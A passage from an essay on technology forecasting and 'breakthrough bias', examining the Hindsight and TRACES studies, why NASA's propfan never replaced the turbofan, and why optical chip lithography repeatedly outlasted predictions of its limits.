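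A forecaster who believes the linear model looks for future progress in the laboratory, while one who believes the chain-linked model also expects a product to keep changing after it goes on sale. Believers in the linear model could easily underrate refinement, but nobody seems to have checked whether they forecast worse. Bush himself made a famous error in the other direction by underrating a new invention. In December 1945, five months after his report, he told a Senate committee that a missile able to carry an atomic bomb between continents would remain out of reach for a very long time. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in 1957.

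### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to trace technologies back to their origins. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport plane. Its teams compared each system with an earlier one and looked for the research "events" behind the improvement. An event was a piece of work that produced new knowledge or showed that an engineering idea was feasible. The teams classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science, and nearly all the science had a practical aim.

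The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), a study published in 1968. It covered magnetic ferrites, the videotape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, which chemists use to trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
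| Technologies | 20 weapons systems | 5 innovations |
| Period searched | Mostly from 1945 onwards | 50 years or more |
| What counted | Work that made a system better than an earlier one | Work that the innovation depended on |
| Number of events | About 700 | About 340 |
| Share from research without a practical aim | 0.3% | 70% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. In the TRACES cases, research without a practical aim was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90 percent of it was complete ten years before. Project Hindsight looked back roughly 20 years, so if weapons followed the same pattern, it would have missed much of this research. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who summarised the project in *Science* in 1967, accepted that the events they counted relied on older theories such as thermodynamics and quantum mechanics.

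The method of counting widened the gap further. Suppose a new transport plane and its predecessor both depend on the same theory of airflow. Project Hindsight would leave the theory out of its comparison, because it doesn't explain why one plane is better than the other. A TRACES history would count it as an essential event, or as several if it took several papers to work out. Both teams also gave every event equal weight, so a modest gain in an engine counted for as much as the transistor. The choice of cases matters too, because a weapons system has thousands of parts that engineers can improve separately, while TRACES picked single innovations, some with obvious roots in science. Each agency's study also produced a result that helped justify its budget.

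Neither study compared breakthroughs with refinements, since research without a practical aim can lead to a small improvement, and an engineering project can produce a new working principle. But Sherwin and Isenson reported that large gains in performance for a given cost came from combining many innovations, most of them modest.

Project Hindsight also addressed the question more relevant to forecasting. Anyone predicting how much better transport planes will be in fifteen years needs to know what usually makes a new plane better than the last one. Popular histories of technology are more like TRACES, because they start from a finished invention and work back to the discoveries that made it possible. A forecaster who has learned mainly from such histories could easily underrate work on existing machines. This is a plausible cause of breakthrough bias, but neither study tested it.

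### Promises and headlines

Researchers and start-ups also have an incentive to promise breakthroughs. A grant application that promises to replace the battery is more exciting than one that promises to make it 2 percent better, and a start-up usually needs to tell investors that its market is about to change. Scientific language has become more promotional. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte reported in the *BMJ* in 2015 that the share of PubMed abstracts containing positive words such as "novel" and "innovative" rose from 2.0 percent in 1974–1980 to 17.5 percent in 2014. Some of that increase may be fashion, and describing work as novel doesn't amount to forecasting a breakthrough.

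Better evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared promises with results. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) found 101 articles published in leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 that explicitly claimed a finding held promise for treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had led to a published randomised trial. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those widely. The articles rarely gave dates, so it's hard to say how many count as failed forecasts, but readers would have been wise to discount the promises heavily.

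An Austrian survey that asked experts about future technologies also provides some evidence. Gunther Tichy (2004) analysed the survey and found that experts who rated their own knowledge of a technology most highly were more optimistic about it. Experts working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributed this optimism to their involvement in the work and to their underestimating the obstacles to putting it into practice. However, experts can be involved in a technology without having a financial interest in it, and those who are more optimistic than their colleagues aren't necessarily wrong.

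These are the most direct links between a proposed cause and actual predictions, but they concern overrating the new technology. They don't show that anyone underrated the established one, which breakthrough bias in the strict sense requires.

News coverage may be one reason people expect progress to come from great inventions. Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge argued in 1965 that an event is more likely to become news if it fits into the time between one edition and the next. Their example was a dam, whose construction goes unreported until the opening ceremony. Similarly, reporters can cover the unveiling of a prototype, but a product that improves by 3 percent every year gives them no particular day to report on. Press forecasts of a propeller revolution in the 1980s fit this pattern. But Galtung and Ruge were writing about foreign news, and a different kind of study would be needed to show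 that people who read more about prototypes make worse predictions about existing technologies.

### Compound growth

The psychological explanation has the best experimental support. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of figures and asked them to extend it by intuition. One series was an index of pollution over five years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index should reach about 22,000. About two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value, and about 90 percent gave less than half. People made the same error when shown graphs, and those who dealt with growth in their daily work did no better.

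The same mistake would make forecasters underestimate most technologies only modestly, because most improve far more slowly than the pollution index, which grew by about 170 percent a year. If performance rises by 4 percent a year, it will be 2.19 times its starting level after twenty years, while someone who adds the first year's gain twenty times will expect 1.80 times. The mistake might matter more for something that improves very quickly. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years, but someone who adds the first year's gain ten times will expect it to grow about fivefold.

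The direction of the error also depends on what the forecaster measures. Suppose the incumbent's cost starts at 1.00 and falls by 4 percent a year. After twenty years it will be about 0.44, but someone who subtracts 0.04 every year will predict 0.20. Here, trouble with compound growth produces incumbent bias, because the forecaster expects the incumbent to improve much more than it does. The same forecaster may also misjudge how fast the challenger improves after launch, so the net effect on a prediction of which technology wins could go either way.

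The experiments also gave people a record of growth and asked them to continue it. A forecaster who compares a future version of a new technology with today's version of an established one hasn't projected the established technology forward at all. Difficulty with compound growth can't explain that omission, because even a straight-line projection would have included some improvement.

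## Why did the propfan not replace the turbofan?

NASA and the main American engine makers developed the propfan, an aircraft engine with exposed, curved blades rather like a propeller's, in the 1970s and 1980s. Newspapers predicted that it would replace the turbofan, the usual jet engine on airliners, but airlines never bought it. Its supporters were wrong mainly about the price of fuel. Its engineers had allowed for better turbofans when they compared the two, although refinement of the turbofan helps explain why the propfan didn't return when fuel became expensive again.

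### How exposed blades save fuel

The core of a turbofan compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine, which drives a large fan inside a casing at the front. Some of the fan's air enters the core and the rest flows around it. The bypass ratio is the amount of air that flows around the core divided by the amount that flows through it.

A higher bypass ratio saves fuel because an engine needs less energy to produce the same thrust if it moves more air at a lower speed. An engine's thrust is the mass of air it handles each second, m, times the increase in the air's speed, from v₀ to v₁. The energy it needs each second is ½m(v₁² − v₀²). Suppose an aircraft flies at speed 1, and its engine takes in one unit of air each second and expels it at speed 2. The thrust is 1 and the energy is 1.5. An engine that takes in two units of air and expels them at speed 1.5 also has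 a thrust of 1, but it needs only 1.25 units of energy, or 17 percent less.

Propulsive efficiency, the share of that energy that moves the aircraft forward, is 67 percent for the first engine and 80 percent for the second. Real engines had similar figures. In *Advanced Subsonic Transport Propulsion*, Nored, Ciepluch and colleagues (1981) put the turbofans of the day at about 65 percent and expected the propfan to be about a fifth more efficient at Mach 0.8 (80 percent of the speed of sound), a typical airliner cruising speed.

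Designers can't keep raising a turbofan's bypass ratio, because a larger fan needs a larger casing, which adds weight and drag. In Pratt & Whitney's studies for NASA, operating costs were lowest at a ratio of about 6, and at higher ratios fuel use eventually stopped falling too. Removing the casing avoids its weight and drag, but ordinary propellers lose efficiency rapidly above about Mach 0.6 as the air flowing over the blades approaches the speed of sound. Daniel Mikkelson of NASA and Carl Rohrbach of Hamilton Standard, a propeller maker, proposed thin blades swept back like a jet's wings. Using eight or ten blades instead of four kept the propeller's diameter reasonable.

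### NASA's three engine projects

The oil embargo of 1973 made saving fuel urgent, and NASA responded with the Aircraft Energy Efficiency Program, a ten-year effort costing $670 million. *The Advanced Turboprop Project*, Bowles and Dawson's history of the propfan, describes the program's three engine projects. Engine Component Improvement would redesign parts of existing turbofans to make them 5 percent more efficient within a few years. The Energy Efficient Engine would be a new turbofan, with an efficiency gain of 10 to 15 percent. The Advanced Turboprop Project would develop the propfan, which NASA expected to use 20 to 30 percent less fuel than existing turbofans. NASA was therefore funding both refinements of the turbofan and a new basic design at the same time to solve the same problem.

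The component project was nearly complete by 1981, when more efficient versions of several existing engines were entering the market. Manufacturers had their own reasons to improve those engines, so the project was not the only cause of the gains.

The Energy Efficient Engine seemed likely to beat its target. By 1981, NASA had set the goal at 12 percent, and Nored and colleagues projected that a finished engine would save 14.8 percent with Pratt & Whitney's design and 14.2 percent with GE's, compared with each company's reference turbofan. More than half of the projected gain came from making individual components more efficient, for example by narrowing the gap between the fan blades and the casing. GE later used technology from the project in the GE90, a large turbofan, according to FlightGlobal.

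The propfan reached flight tests but not airline service. GE used blade technology from its propfan in the GE90 turbofan. Bowles and Dawson also credit NASA's project with gearbox designs, noise reductions and ways of keeping blades stable that manufacturers had used by the 1990s, including in large turbofans. Some of the money spent on the propfan therefore improved the turbofan, which a forecaster would have missed by assuming that propfan research would help only propfans.

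### The forecasts and the flights

NASA's managers had to win over Congress and a sceptical industry, and their enthusiasm reached the press. By the early 1980s, news articles were predicting a propeller revolution, with the new engines expected on airliners by the 1990s.

GE surprised NASA in 1983 with a rival design, the unducted fan. Its turbine directly drove two rows of blades turning in opposite directions, without the heavy gearbox that NASA's design needed. At the Paris Air Show in 1985, Boeing promoted the 7J7, a 150-seat airliner built around the engine, with brochures promising "2,500 Days", or a little under seven years. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Short, Happy Life of the Prop-fan*, the aircraft was supposed to burn half as much fuel as the Airbus A320, a turbofan airliner of about the same size that had yet to fly.

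GE's engine first flew on 20 August 1986, on a Boeing 727. NASA's design followed in 1987 on a modified Gulfstream II business jet. In 1988, when GE showed its engine at the Farnborough air show, Ron Welsch, GE's general manager of commercial operations, told *Flight International* that the engine was certain to be launched and only the timing was undecided.

Bowles and Dawson say that the 1987 flights confirmed the predicted savings of 20 to 30 percent. That is good evidence that the blades worked, but a single experimental engine on a test aircraft can't show how much an airline would save, which also depends on the weight of the aircraft and its soundproofing, and on how often the engine needs repair. Van Zante's 2015 NASA paper, *Progress in Open Rotor Research*, also reports real savings, but with noise and structural problems that engineers still had to overcome.

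In 1979, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, drafted a review concluding that much of the fuel saving NASA attributed to the propfan would not be realised. NASA's managers objected strongly, and one accused the auditors of being ignorant of the project's "inherent uncertainties". The version published in 1980 said only that the engine's use on airliners in 1995 was uncertain but had gained support. The draft was right about the outcome, but anyone collecting forecasts from published reports today would find the softer version.

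Potential buyers had doubts too. At the Paris show in 1985, Boeing showed Lufthansa's technical director, Reinhardt Abraham, a chart of the 7J7's economic advantages over the A320. Abraham offered to buy 20 aircraft if Boeing would guarantee the figures, knowing that it couldn't. GE's market analyst recalled that airlines' planning staff were sometimes eager, but their operations staff never were. The confident forecasts of the propfan's success came largely from its developers and the press, not from the industry as a whole.

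### Savings compared with what?

NASA's engineers knew that the propfan would have to compete with future turbofans. Dugan, Bencze and Williams (1977), in *Advanced Turboprop Technology Development*, reviewed design studies by three aircraft makers. Lockheed compared propfan and turbofan aircraft that used the same technology, expected to be available in 1985, and found that the propfan would save 20.4 percent of the fuel. Boeing made a similar comparison and found a saving of about 13 percent, partly because it assumed that the propfan would be noisier and need heavier soundproofing. Douglas compared a propfan version of its DC-9 with the existing aircraft, which had older engines, and found a saving of 27 to 33 percent.

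Later NASA papers also gave savings against both current and advanced turbofans:

| Year of estimate | Saving against turbofans in use | Saving against advanced turbofans |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 20–40% | 10–20% |
| 1981 | 30–35% | 15–20% on most medium and long flights |
| 1984 | 50–60% | 15–30% |

The last row comes from *Fuel savings potential of the NASA Advanced Turboprop Program* (1984). If its two low figures belong together, and so do its two high ones, an aircraft with advanced turbofans would have used a little over 40 percent less fuel than the existing fleet. Most of the 50 to 60 percent saving would then have come from improvements that didn't require a propfan. The paper gives both comparisons, but a reader who saw only the 50 to 60 percent figure could easily have credited the propfan with the whole saving.

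Some turbofan improvements also helped the propfan. Both engines need a core, so a better compressor or turbine saves fuel in either. Nored and colleagues wrote that if a new turbofan used 15 percent less fuel than a conventional one, a propfan with an equally good core could use 30 to 35 percent less. But better fans and higher bypass ratios give the turbofan some of the propulsive efficiency that was the propfan's main advantage.

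Even a better engine core, which helps both designs, can make a propfan less worth buying. Suppose a turbofan burns 100 units of fuel on a flight and a propfan burns 80. If a better core cuts both figures by a quarter, they fall to 75 and 60. The propfan still uses 20 percent less fuel, but it now saves 15 units instead of 20. If its extra purchase and maintenance costs per flight equal the price of 17 units of fuel, it was worth buying before the improvement but not after.

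### Why airlines kept the turbofan

Bowles and Dawson attribute the propfan's failure to cheaper fuel, which they call the one contingency NASA's engineers never anticipated. Strong evidence supports this. GE had expected jet fuel to reach $2 to $2.20 a gallon by the mid to late 1980s. In 1988 it cost 65 cents, which Welsch admitted was too little to justify the unducted fan. If it were "a buck or so", he said, airlines would be clamouring for the engine.

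NASA's engineers had also considered a scenario, in the 1981 paper, in which fuel prices rose 20 percent a year and other costs 10 percent. By 2000, this would make fuel more than five times as expensive relative to everything else. They said this was not a forecast, but they thought it was probably safe to assume that fuel would dominate operating costs for the foreseeable future.

However, after inflation, fuel in 1988 cost about as much as airlines had paid in 1977. American consumer prices had nearly doubled, so 65 cents was worth about 33 cents in 1977 money. At nearly that price, 30 cents a gallon, Dugan and colleagues had expected the propfan to cut direct operating costs by 3 to 6 percent compared with an equally advanced turbofan. At 60 cents, they expected 5 to 10 percent. The later fall in prices therefore removed the much stronger case that GE and Boeing had built on the price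 rises of 1979 to 1981, and left roughly the modest case of 1977.

A saving of 3 to 6 percent could easily be lost. Airlines would have had to buy a new aircraft as well as a new engine, because the 7J7 and its competitors carried their propfans at the tail to make room for the blades and keep noise out of the cabin. John Facey, who managed the propfan programme at NASA headquarters, wrote in 1988 that the fuel savings wouldn't cover the higher initial cost of such an aircraft.

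Turbofans were also becoming more reliable, which comparisons of fuel use didn't measure. Smithsonian magazine reports that engineers expected to make the unducted fan reliable by earlier standards, but turbofans were becoming much more reliable than that. The propfan therefore had to compete with improving turbofans on maintenance as well as fuel use. This is some evidence of breakthrough bias, although the airlines' operations staff seem to have noticed the problem even if the press did not.

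Boeing's sales forecast for the 737 is a clearer example of underrating a refined product. In 1981 the company hoped to sell 500 more of the plane, then its weakest seller, before closing the production line. It launched the 737-300, with quieter turbofans, as a quick fix, and had sold more than 1,000 by the end of 1987. All used the CFM56, an engine made by GE and the French company Snecma that had sold slowly until then. GE's engine chief, Brian Rowe, later said that launching the unducted fan would have meant "killing our own business". The sales reflect demand as well as engineering, but they gave GE a good reason to keep refining the CFM56.

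Boeing postponed the 7J7 in August 1987. McDonnell Douglas kept trying to launch a propfan airliner, but GE wanted 100 to 150 orders before committing, and no orders came. In 1989, McDonnell Douglas chose a conventional turbofan for its next aircraft, citing airlines' concerns about the propfan's technical risks.

Passenger resistance was probably not the main obstacle. When United Airlines surveyed 4,069 passengers in the 1970s, only 14 percent said they would rather not fly on a propfan. The survey was hardly neutral, since the airline told passengers that the blades looked more like a fan's than a propeller's and drew the blades as plain circles. Still, few passengers seemed to care what kind of engine the plane had.

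### When fuel became expensive again

The propfan did not return when fuel became expensive, which suggests that cheap fuel had not been its only problem. Around 2007, FlightGlobal put fuel at almost 40 percent of airlines' direct operating costs, compared with 25 percent before 1972. Rising oil prices revived research into engines with exposed blades, but the next generation of single-aisle airliners, the Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX, still used turbofans.

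The propfan did not replace the turbofan partly because turbofans kept improving. According to GE figures from the late 1980s, an MD-80 with older JT8D engines burned about 1.3 pounds of fuel per pound of payload, while an A320 with CFM56 engines burned about 0.8, or 38 percent less. GE expected a planned airliner with unducted fans to burn about 0.5. These figures compare whole aircraft, so engines account for only part of the differences. The makers of the A320neo and 737 MAX engines later advertised fuel savings of roughly 15 percent over the previous generation.

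A further 15 percent fuel saving wouldn't have matched the propfan GE had described, let alone one with a modern core. But the turbofans that provided it had no exposed blades and fitted under the wings of updated versions of existing aircraft. Smithsonian magazine observed in the 2000s that better turbofans had left less to gain from a propfan, and doubted whether the 1980s designs could meet newer noise rules. Turbofans could therefore prevail without beating the propfan on fuel, as long as the remaining gain was too small to justify the cost and risk of a new kind of aircraft.

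The geared turbofan provides better evidence that engineers underrated a refinement. A gearbox between the fan and the turbine that drives it lets each turn at its most efficient speed. In studies for NASA's Energy Efficient Engine, Pratt & Whitney estimated that the gearbox would cut fuel use by 2.2 percent, while GE estimated that it would raise fuel use by 1.9 percent because of the extra weight and drag. Nored and colleagues reported that the benefits didn't justify a major product change, and called the propfan "considerably more attractive". Pratt & Whitney later put a geared turbofan into service on the A320neo, while no airline has flown the propfan. Still, the 1981 judgement concerned a particular design with the technology of the day, and may have been reasonable.

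### The open fan and the geared turbofan in 2026

Many of the same companies are now developing engines with exposed blades again. In 2021 CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and Safran, Snecma's successor, unveiled its RISE programme to develop what it calls the open fan. GE's engine of the 1980s had two rows of blades spinning in opposite directions, but the new one has a single spinning row followed by stationary vanes that straighten the flow. CFM aims for it to use 20 percent less fuel than the newest engines of its class, including CFM's own Leap turbofan, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Airbus et CFM International travaillent sur l'A380 Flight Lab* (2026).

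Noise was a serious concern in the 1980s, and better computer models have since helped engineers design quieter blades. AIN's *CFM Ramps RISE Open Fan Engine Testing* (2024) reports a CFM representative's claim that tests had shown an open fan could be quieter than the Leap. The claim comes from the engine's manufacturer, and no full-size version has yet flown.

The flight tests have also slipped. In 2023, CFM expected them around the middle of the decade (ASDNews, *CFM International's RISE Program on Track*, 2023). It now plans to fly the engine on an Airbus A380 by the end of the decade (CFM International, 2026). GE Aerospace's *Open Fan Advances Toward Flight Test Demonstration* (2026) reports about 500 test campaigns in the programme's first five years, but these covered separate technologies, such as the fan, the core and hybrid-electric systems.

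Pratt & Whitney is refining its geared turbofan instead. On 24 September 2026, it and United Airlines announced the delivery of the first aircraft with an updated version, the GTF Advantage. GSMinfo's *Airbus A321XLR отримав новий двигун* reports that the engine has 4 to 8 percent more thrust at take-off and can run up to twice as long before it needs an overhaul. Pratt & Whitney also plans a second-generation geared turbofan for the next single-aisle airliners. It argues that installation difficulties, noise and manufacturing problems would reduce the overall benefit of an open fan. Rolls-Royce has also decided against exposed blades for the next generation of aircraft, citing safety and certification.

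Durability matters to airlines because today's turbofans have had serious durability problems. FlightGlobal's *CFM and P&W are hedging their next-turbofan bets* attributes the problems partly to the high temperatures and pressures that make the engines efficient. This could favour the open fan if refining the turbofan further means running it even hotter. But the open fan needs an advanced core too, and after years of disruption airlines may be less willing to try a new design. The head of AerCap, an aircraft leasing company, said in 2025 that he didn't want to hear about novel engines until manufacturers had fixed the current ones.

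Like some of the figures from the 1970s, CFM's 20 percent target compares a future engine with one already in service. The target is measured against the Leap, but the open fan would compete with turbofans designed for the mid to late 2030s. If a new turbofan used 10 percent less fuel than the Leap, and the open fan met its target, the open fan's advantage would be about 11 percent. GE Aerospace has said that the new cores and materials from RISE would work in other designs, so some of them could help produce such a turbofan. CFM is already testing some of its new turbine parts in a Leap. In February 2026, Reuters reported that CFM was also studying an advanced turbofan, although Safran's chief executive described this as preparation "for any scenario" and still expected the open fan to save the most fuel. Pratt & Whitney's owner, RTX, has filed patents on exposed-blade engines.

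Airbus expects to choose the design of its next single-aisle aircraft in 2030, and it may not be able to offer both an open fan and a turbofan. An open fan is so large that it needs a different wing to keep the blades clear of the ground. Lars Wagner, who runs Airbus's airliner business, said in October 2026 that the company would "probably not" offer both, according to AIN's *Assessing Airbus' Engine Options for Next-Gen Narrowbody Airliner* (2026). Airbus would prefer to give airlines a choice of two engine suppliers, but only CFM is actively developing an open fan, so choosing one would probably mean relying on CFM alone.

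## Why did optical chip printing outlast the forecasts of its end?

Experts in chip printing repeatedly set limits for the established technology that it later passed, whereas the engineers who compared propfans with turbofans had allowed for better turbofans. Chipmakers print circuits with light, a process called optical lithography, and in the late 1970s experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it within about a decade. Their formula for the smallest feature that light can print was sound, but several of the numbers they put into it were based on the equipment and working habits of the time.

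### How light prints a circuit

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The manufacturer coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive chemical, and shines light through a mask, a template that carries the circuit pattern. Lenses or mirrors focus the pattern on the resist. A chemical developer washes away the exposed resist, and the manufacturer etches the bare areas or deposits material on them. Each round adds one layer, which has to line up precisely with the layers below. A chip needed up to twenty rounds in the early 1990s and needs dozens today.

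Smaller features let a manufacturer fit more transistors on each wafer, and smaller circuits run faster and cooler. *Limits of Lithography* (2001) credits lithography with about half of the improvement in integrated circuits' cost per function, because the cost of printing a wafer stayed roughly constant while the number of transistors rose sharply. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes printing machines of the late 1960s that cost a few thousand dollars and produced features 10 to 15 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). By 1994, a machine cost two to three million dollars and could print features well under one micrometre wide.

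Two equations govern what a machine can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / NA²

Resolution is the width of the smallest feature, so lower is better. The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. The factor k1 reflects the quality of the resist, the mask and the manufacturing process, and k2 is a constant of about 0.5. Depth of focus is the distance over which the image stays sharp, which matters because wafers are never perfectly flat or perfectly positioned.

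Doubling a lens's numerical aperture halves the width of the features it prints, but it also cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Halving the wavelength gives the same reduction in feature width and only halves the depth of focus. Shorter wavelengths therefore looked like the better way to print smaller features, and X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than visible or ultraviolet light.

### A limit of 1.44 micrometres

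Henderson reconstructs how experts in the late 1970s calculated the limit of optical lithography. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus at least three times the resolution. With the constants k1 at 1 and k2 at 0.5, the resolution is wavelength / NA and the depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / NA², where NA is the numerical aperture. To meet the chipmakers' requirement, the numerical aperture can't exceed 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167. The shortest wavelength that experts considered practical was 0.240 micrometres, so they put the smallest possible feature at 0.240 / 0.167, or about 1.44 micrometres.

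Henderson calls light of this wavelength the "i-line", which seems to be a slip. The i-line of a mercury lamp is at 0.365 micrometres, as Lin notes in *Marching of the microlithography horses*, and would have given a limit of about 2.2. The slip doesn't affect Henderson's argument, because changing the other numbers improves the result by the same proportion at any wavelength.

The limit on numerical aperture did not hold, partly because lenses improved. The leading machines of the late 1970s focused light with curved mirrors, which were very hard to build with a numerical aperture above 0.167. Glass lenses could go higher, but experts thought lens-making had little room left to improve. Then Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the industry in the early 1980s and repeatedly improved lens design. By Lin's figures, a glass lens with a numerical aperture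 of 0.28 could beat the supposed limit without a shorter wavelength, printing features of 1.25 micrometres with ordinary 0.436-micrometre light.

Some of the evidence against the limit may already have been available when experts proposed it. Henderson dates the first machines with such lenses to 1978, but Lin describes a Canon machine from 1975 with a numerical aperture of 0.31. These machines could print only a small area at a time, so they exposed one part of the wafer, moved the wafer and exposed the next part. This was a new arrangement of familiar parts, which Henderson and her colleague Kim Clark call architectural innovation. The survival of optical lithography can be credited to refinement only if that redesign counts as refinement.

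Chipmakers also put more effort into controlling focus, and by the early 1990s the best of them needed a depth of focus only about equal to the resolution. With a ratio of 1:1 instead of 3:1, the same algebra allows a numerical aperture of 0.5 and a feature of 0.240 / 0.5, or 0.48 micrometres. The image then stays sharp over only 0.48 micrometres, compared with about 4.3 under the old rule, so chipmakers had to control focus about nine times as precisely.

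Finally, better resists and tighter process control reduced k1 from about 1 to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research laboratories. With k1 at 0.5, the smallest feature falls to 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the original limit at the same wavelength.

Henderson concludes that long experience with one kind of machine had led experts to mistake its current performance for an absolute limit. Her account of their reasoning is unusually well supported, because she interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry, but it covers a single industry whose forecasts had already failed. The experts of 1994 may have been making the same mistake. Henderson reports that they expected optical lithography to reach its limit at about 0.20 micrometres, which at the industry's rate of progress meant it would be replaced for making the most advanced chips within three or four years.

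### The promise of X-rays and electron beams

Electron beams could already draw much finer features than light could. Researchers used them to draw lines less than 0.1 micrometres wide in 1960 and a feature of 0.01 micrometres three years later, according to *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* (Pease, 2005). Chip History's *Paradigms of Maskless Lithography* (1999) traces predictions that electron beams would replace optical lithography back to 1965. That year, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, mentioned researchers' interest in electron beams but said optical methods were good enough for the chips he expected. By 1977, at least one company was using electron beams in limited production, and a trade journal called them "Now a Practical LSI Production Tool".

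Electron beams were supposed to replace optical printing, but they were too slow. Light prints a whole pattern at once, while an electron beam has to draw it piece by piece, and using more electrons to go faster blurs the image because they repel one another. Optics & Photonics News reported in 2010 that electron-beam machines managed a fraction of a wafer an hour, while the best optical machines printed 200 wafer layers. Electron beams did become the standard way to make the masks used in optical printing, since speed matters less in mask making.

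X-ray lithography could print a whole pattern at once, but no lens could focus the X-rays, so the mask had to sit a few hundredths of a millimetre above the wafer and cast a shadow. The mask's pattern therefore had to be as fine as the finished circuit, whereas an optical machine could shrink the image of a mask four or five times larger. When research began on X-rays from synchrotrons, the ring-shaped machines that produced them, people expected optical lithography to reach its useful limit at about one micrometre, according to Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography*.

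IBM made the largest American investment in X-ray lithography. Henderson puts its total spending at over a billion dollars but gives no source. Physics Today reported in 1991 that IBM estimated the cost of its new X-ray facility in East Fishkill, New York, at about $100 million. Tech Monitor reported in *Oxford Instruments to deliver its synchrotron to IBM next month* that IBM expected to start using the synchrotron for 256-megabit memory chips around 1998.

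In *IBM advanced lithography facility*, the facility's engineers Lesoine and Leavey (1998) called X-ray lithography "the most likely successor to conventional optical lithography", although the facility was still doing development work. They reported that the synchrotron was available about 99 percent of the time and that test chips with X-ray layers worked about as often as those printed with light. But a speck of dirt taller than the gap between mask and wafer could damage the mask, and printing features of 0.07 micrometres would require halving the usual gap to a hundredth of a millimetre. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, says that IBM and the Japanese company NTT eventually abandoned the technology because they judged its mask problems unsolvable.

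Experts had overrated X-ray lithography and underrated optical lithography, and the second error made the first worse. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres. By 1994, according to Henderson, an X-ray machine had to be accurate to within 0.1 micrometres to replace an optical one, which required much better masks. IBM used X-rays in 1989 to make a simple working circuit with features of 0.5 micrometres. If optical lithography had stopped at 1.44 micrometres, chipmakers would have had a strong reason to put up with X-rays' faults. This is better evidence of breakthrough bias in the strict sense than the propfan, because the experts wrote down a limit for the existing technology that was far too pessimistic.

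Cost also favoured optical printing. *Limits of Lithography* argues that making small improvements to optical machines had always been cheaper than replacing them. Pease's rule of thumb was that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it. The exact multiple is hard to defend, but chipmakers had invested heavily in optical equipment, and a rival technology that printed slightly finer features would not have justified replacing it.

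### Getting more from the same light

Optical lithography also gained from ideas that its early critics hadn't considered. Marc Levenson and colleagues at IBM proposed the phase-shift mask in 1980. When light passes through two neighbouring openings in an ordinary mask, it spreads and can blur the dark strip between them. A phase-shift mask varies in thickness, so the light waves from the two openings arrive out of step and cancel each other in the strip. The idea received little attention at first, but in 1991 two Japanese firms announced that they had used it to make simple devices with features of 0.17 to 0.18 micrometres.

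According to Optics & Photonics News, between 1990 and 2010 the wavelength fell from 365 to 193 nanometres (thousandths of a micrometre), the numerical aperture rose from 0.5 to 1.35, and k1 fell from 0.7 to 0.27. These changes shrank the smallest feature by factors of about 1.9, 2.7 and 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 13. If each halving of feature size counts equally, the shorter wavelength contributed a quarter of the gain, although the experts of the late 1970s had considered it the only practical way to print smaller features.

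A numerical aperture above 1 is impossible in air. Immersion lithography exceeds that limit by filling the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which bends light more strongly. In *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, Levinson (2002) wrote that "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced", the industry would need a new technology to reach the 45-nanometre generation of chips. Levinson chaired the American lithography group for the industry's official roadmap. Chipmakers reached that generation with optical machines, but immersion was arguably the kind of invention he had allowed for.

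Levinson's next estimate was better. In Levinson (2003), he put the limit of immersion lithography at about 36 nanometres, using light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres. The industry abandoned that wavelength because of problems with materials and the cost of growing crystals for the lenses. It refined the 193-nanometre machines instead, and by 2010 they could print 38-nanometre features in one exposure.

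| Date of estimate | Supposed limit of optical lithography (nanometres) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5,000 | An engineer quoted by Lin |
| Late 1970s | 1,440 | Industry experts, in Henderson's reconstruction |
| 1987 | 180 | Lin |
| 1994 | 200 | Industry experts, reported by Henderson |
| 2003 | 36 | Levinson |

Lin underestimated optical lithography even though he worked on it himself. He explains that in 1987 he didn't foresee chemical-mechanical polishing. This process flattens the wafer between layers, which reduced the depth of focus that chipmakers needed from 650 nanometres to less than 200.

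Levinson's estimate held up because the terms in the formula could hardly be improved further. In a single exposure k1 can't go below 0.25, however good the resist, and chipmakers had reached 0.27. They also failed to find a practical liquid that bends light much more than water does. But they found they could print a pattern in several stages. One method prints half the lines, then prints the other half in the spaces between them. Another coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and removes the line, leaving two narrow lines in place of one.

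Flagello writes in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that by 2016 multiple patterning had taken optical lithography to features a twentieth as wide as the light's wavelength, and that "nobody predicted this". Flagello worked for Nikon, which sells optical machines, and doubted the value of the competing technology, extreme ultraviolet lithography. Multiple patterning also had serious drawbacks, because each extra stage takes time and adds another chance of misalignment.

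### Extreme ultraviolet arrives late

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used in immersion machines. An EUV machine makes this light by firing lasers at 50,000 drops of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors.

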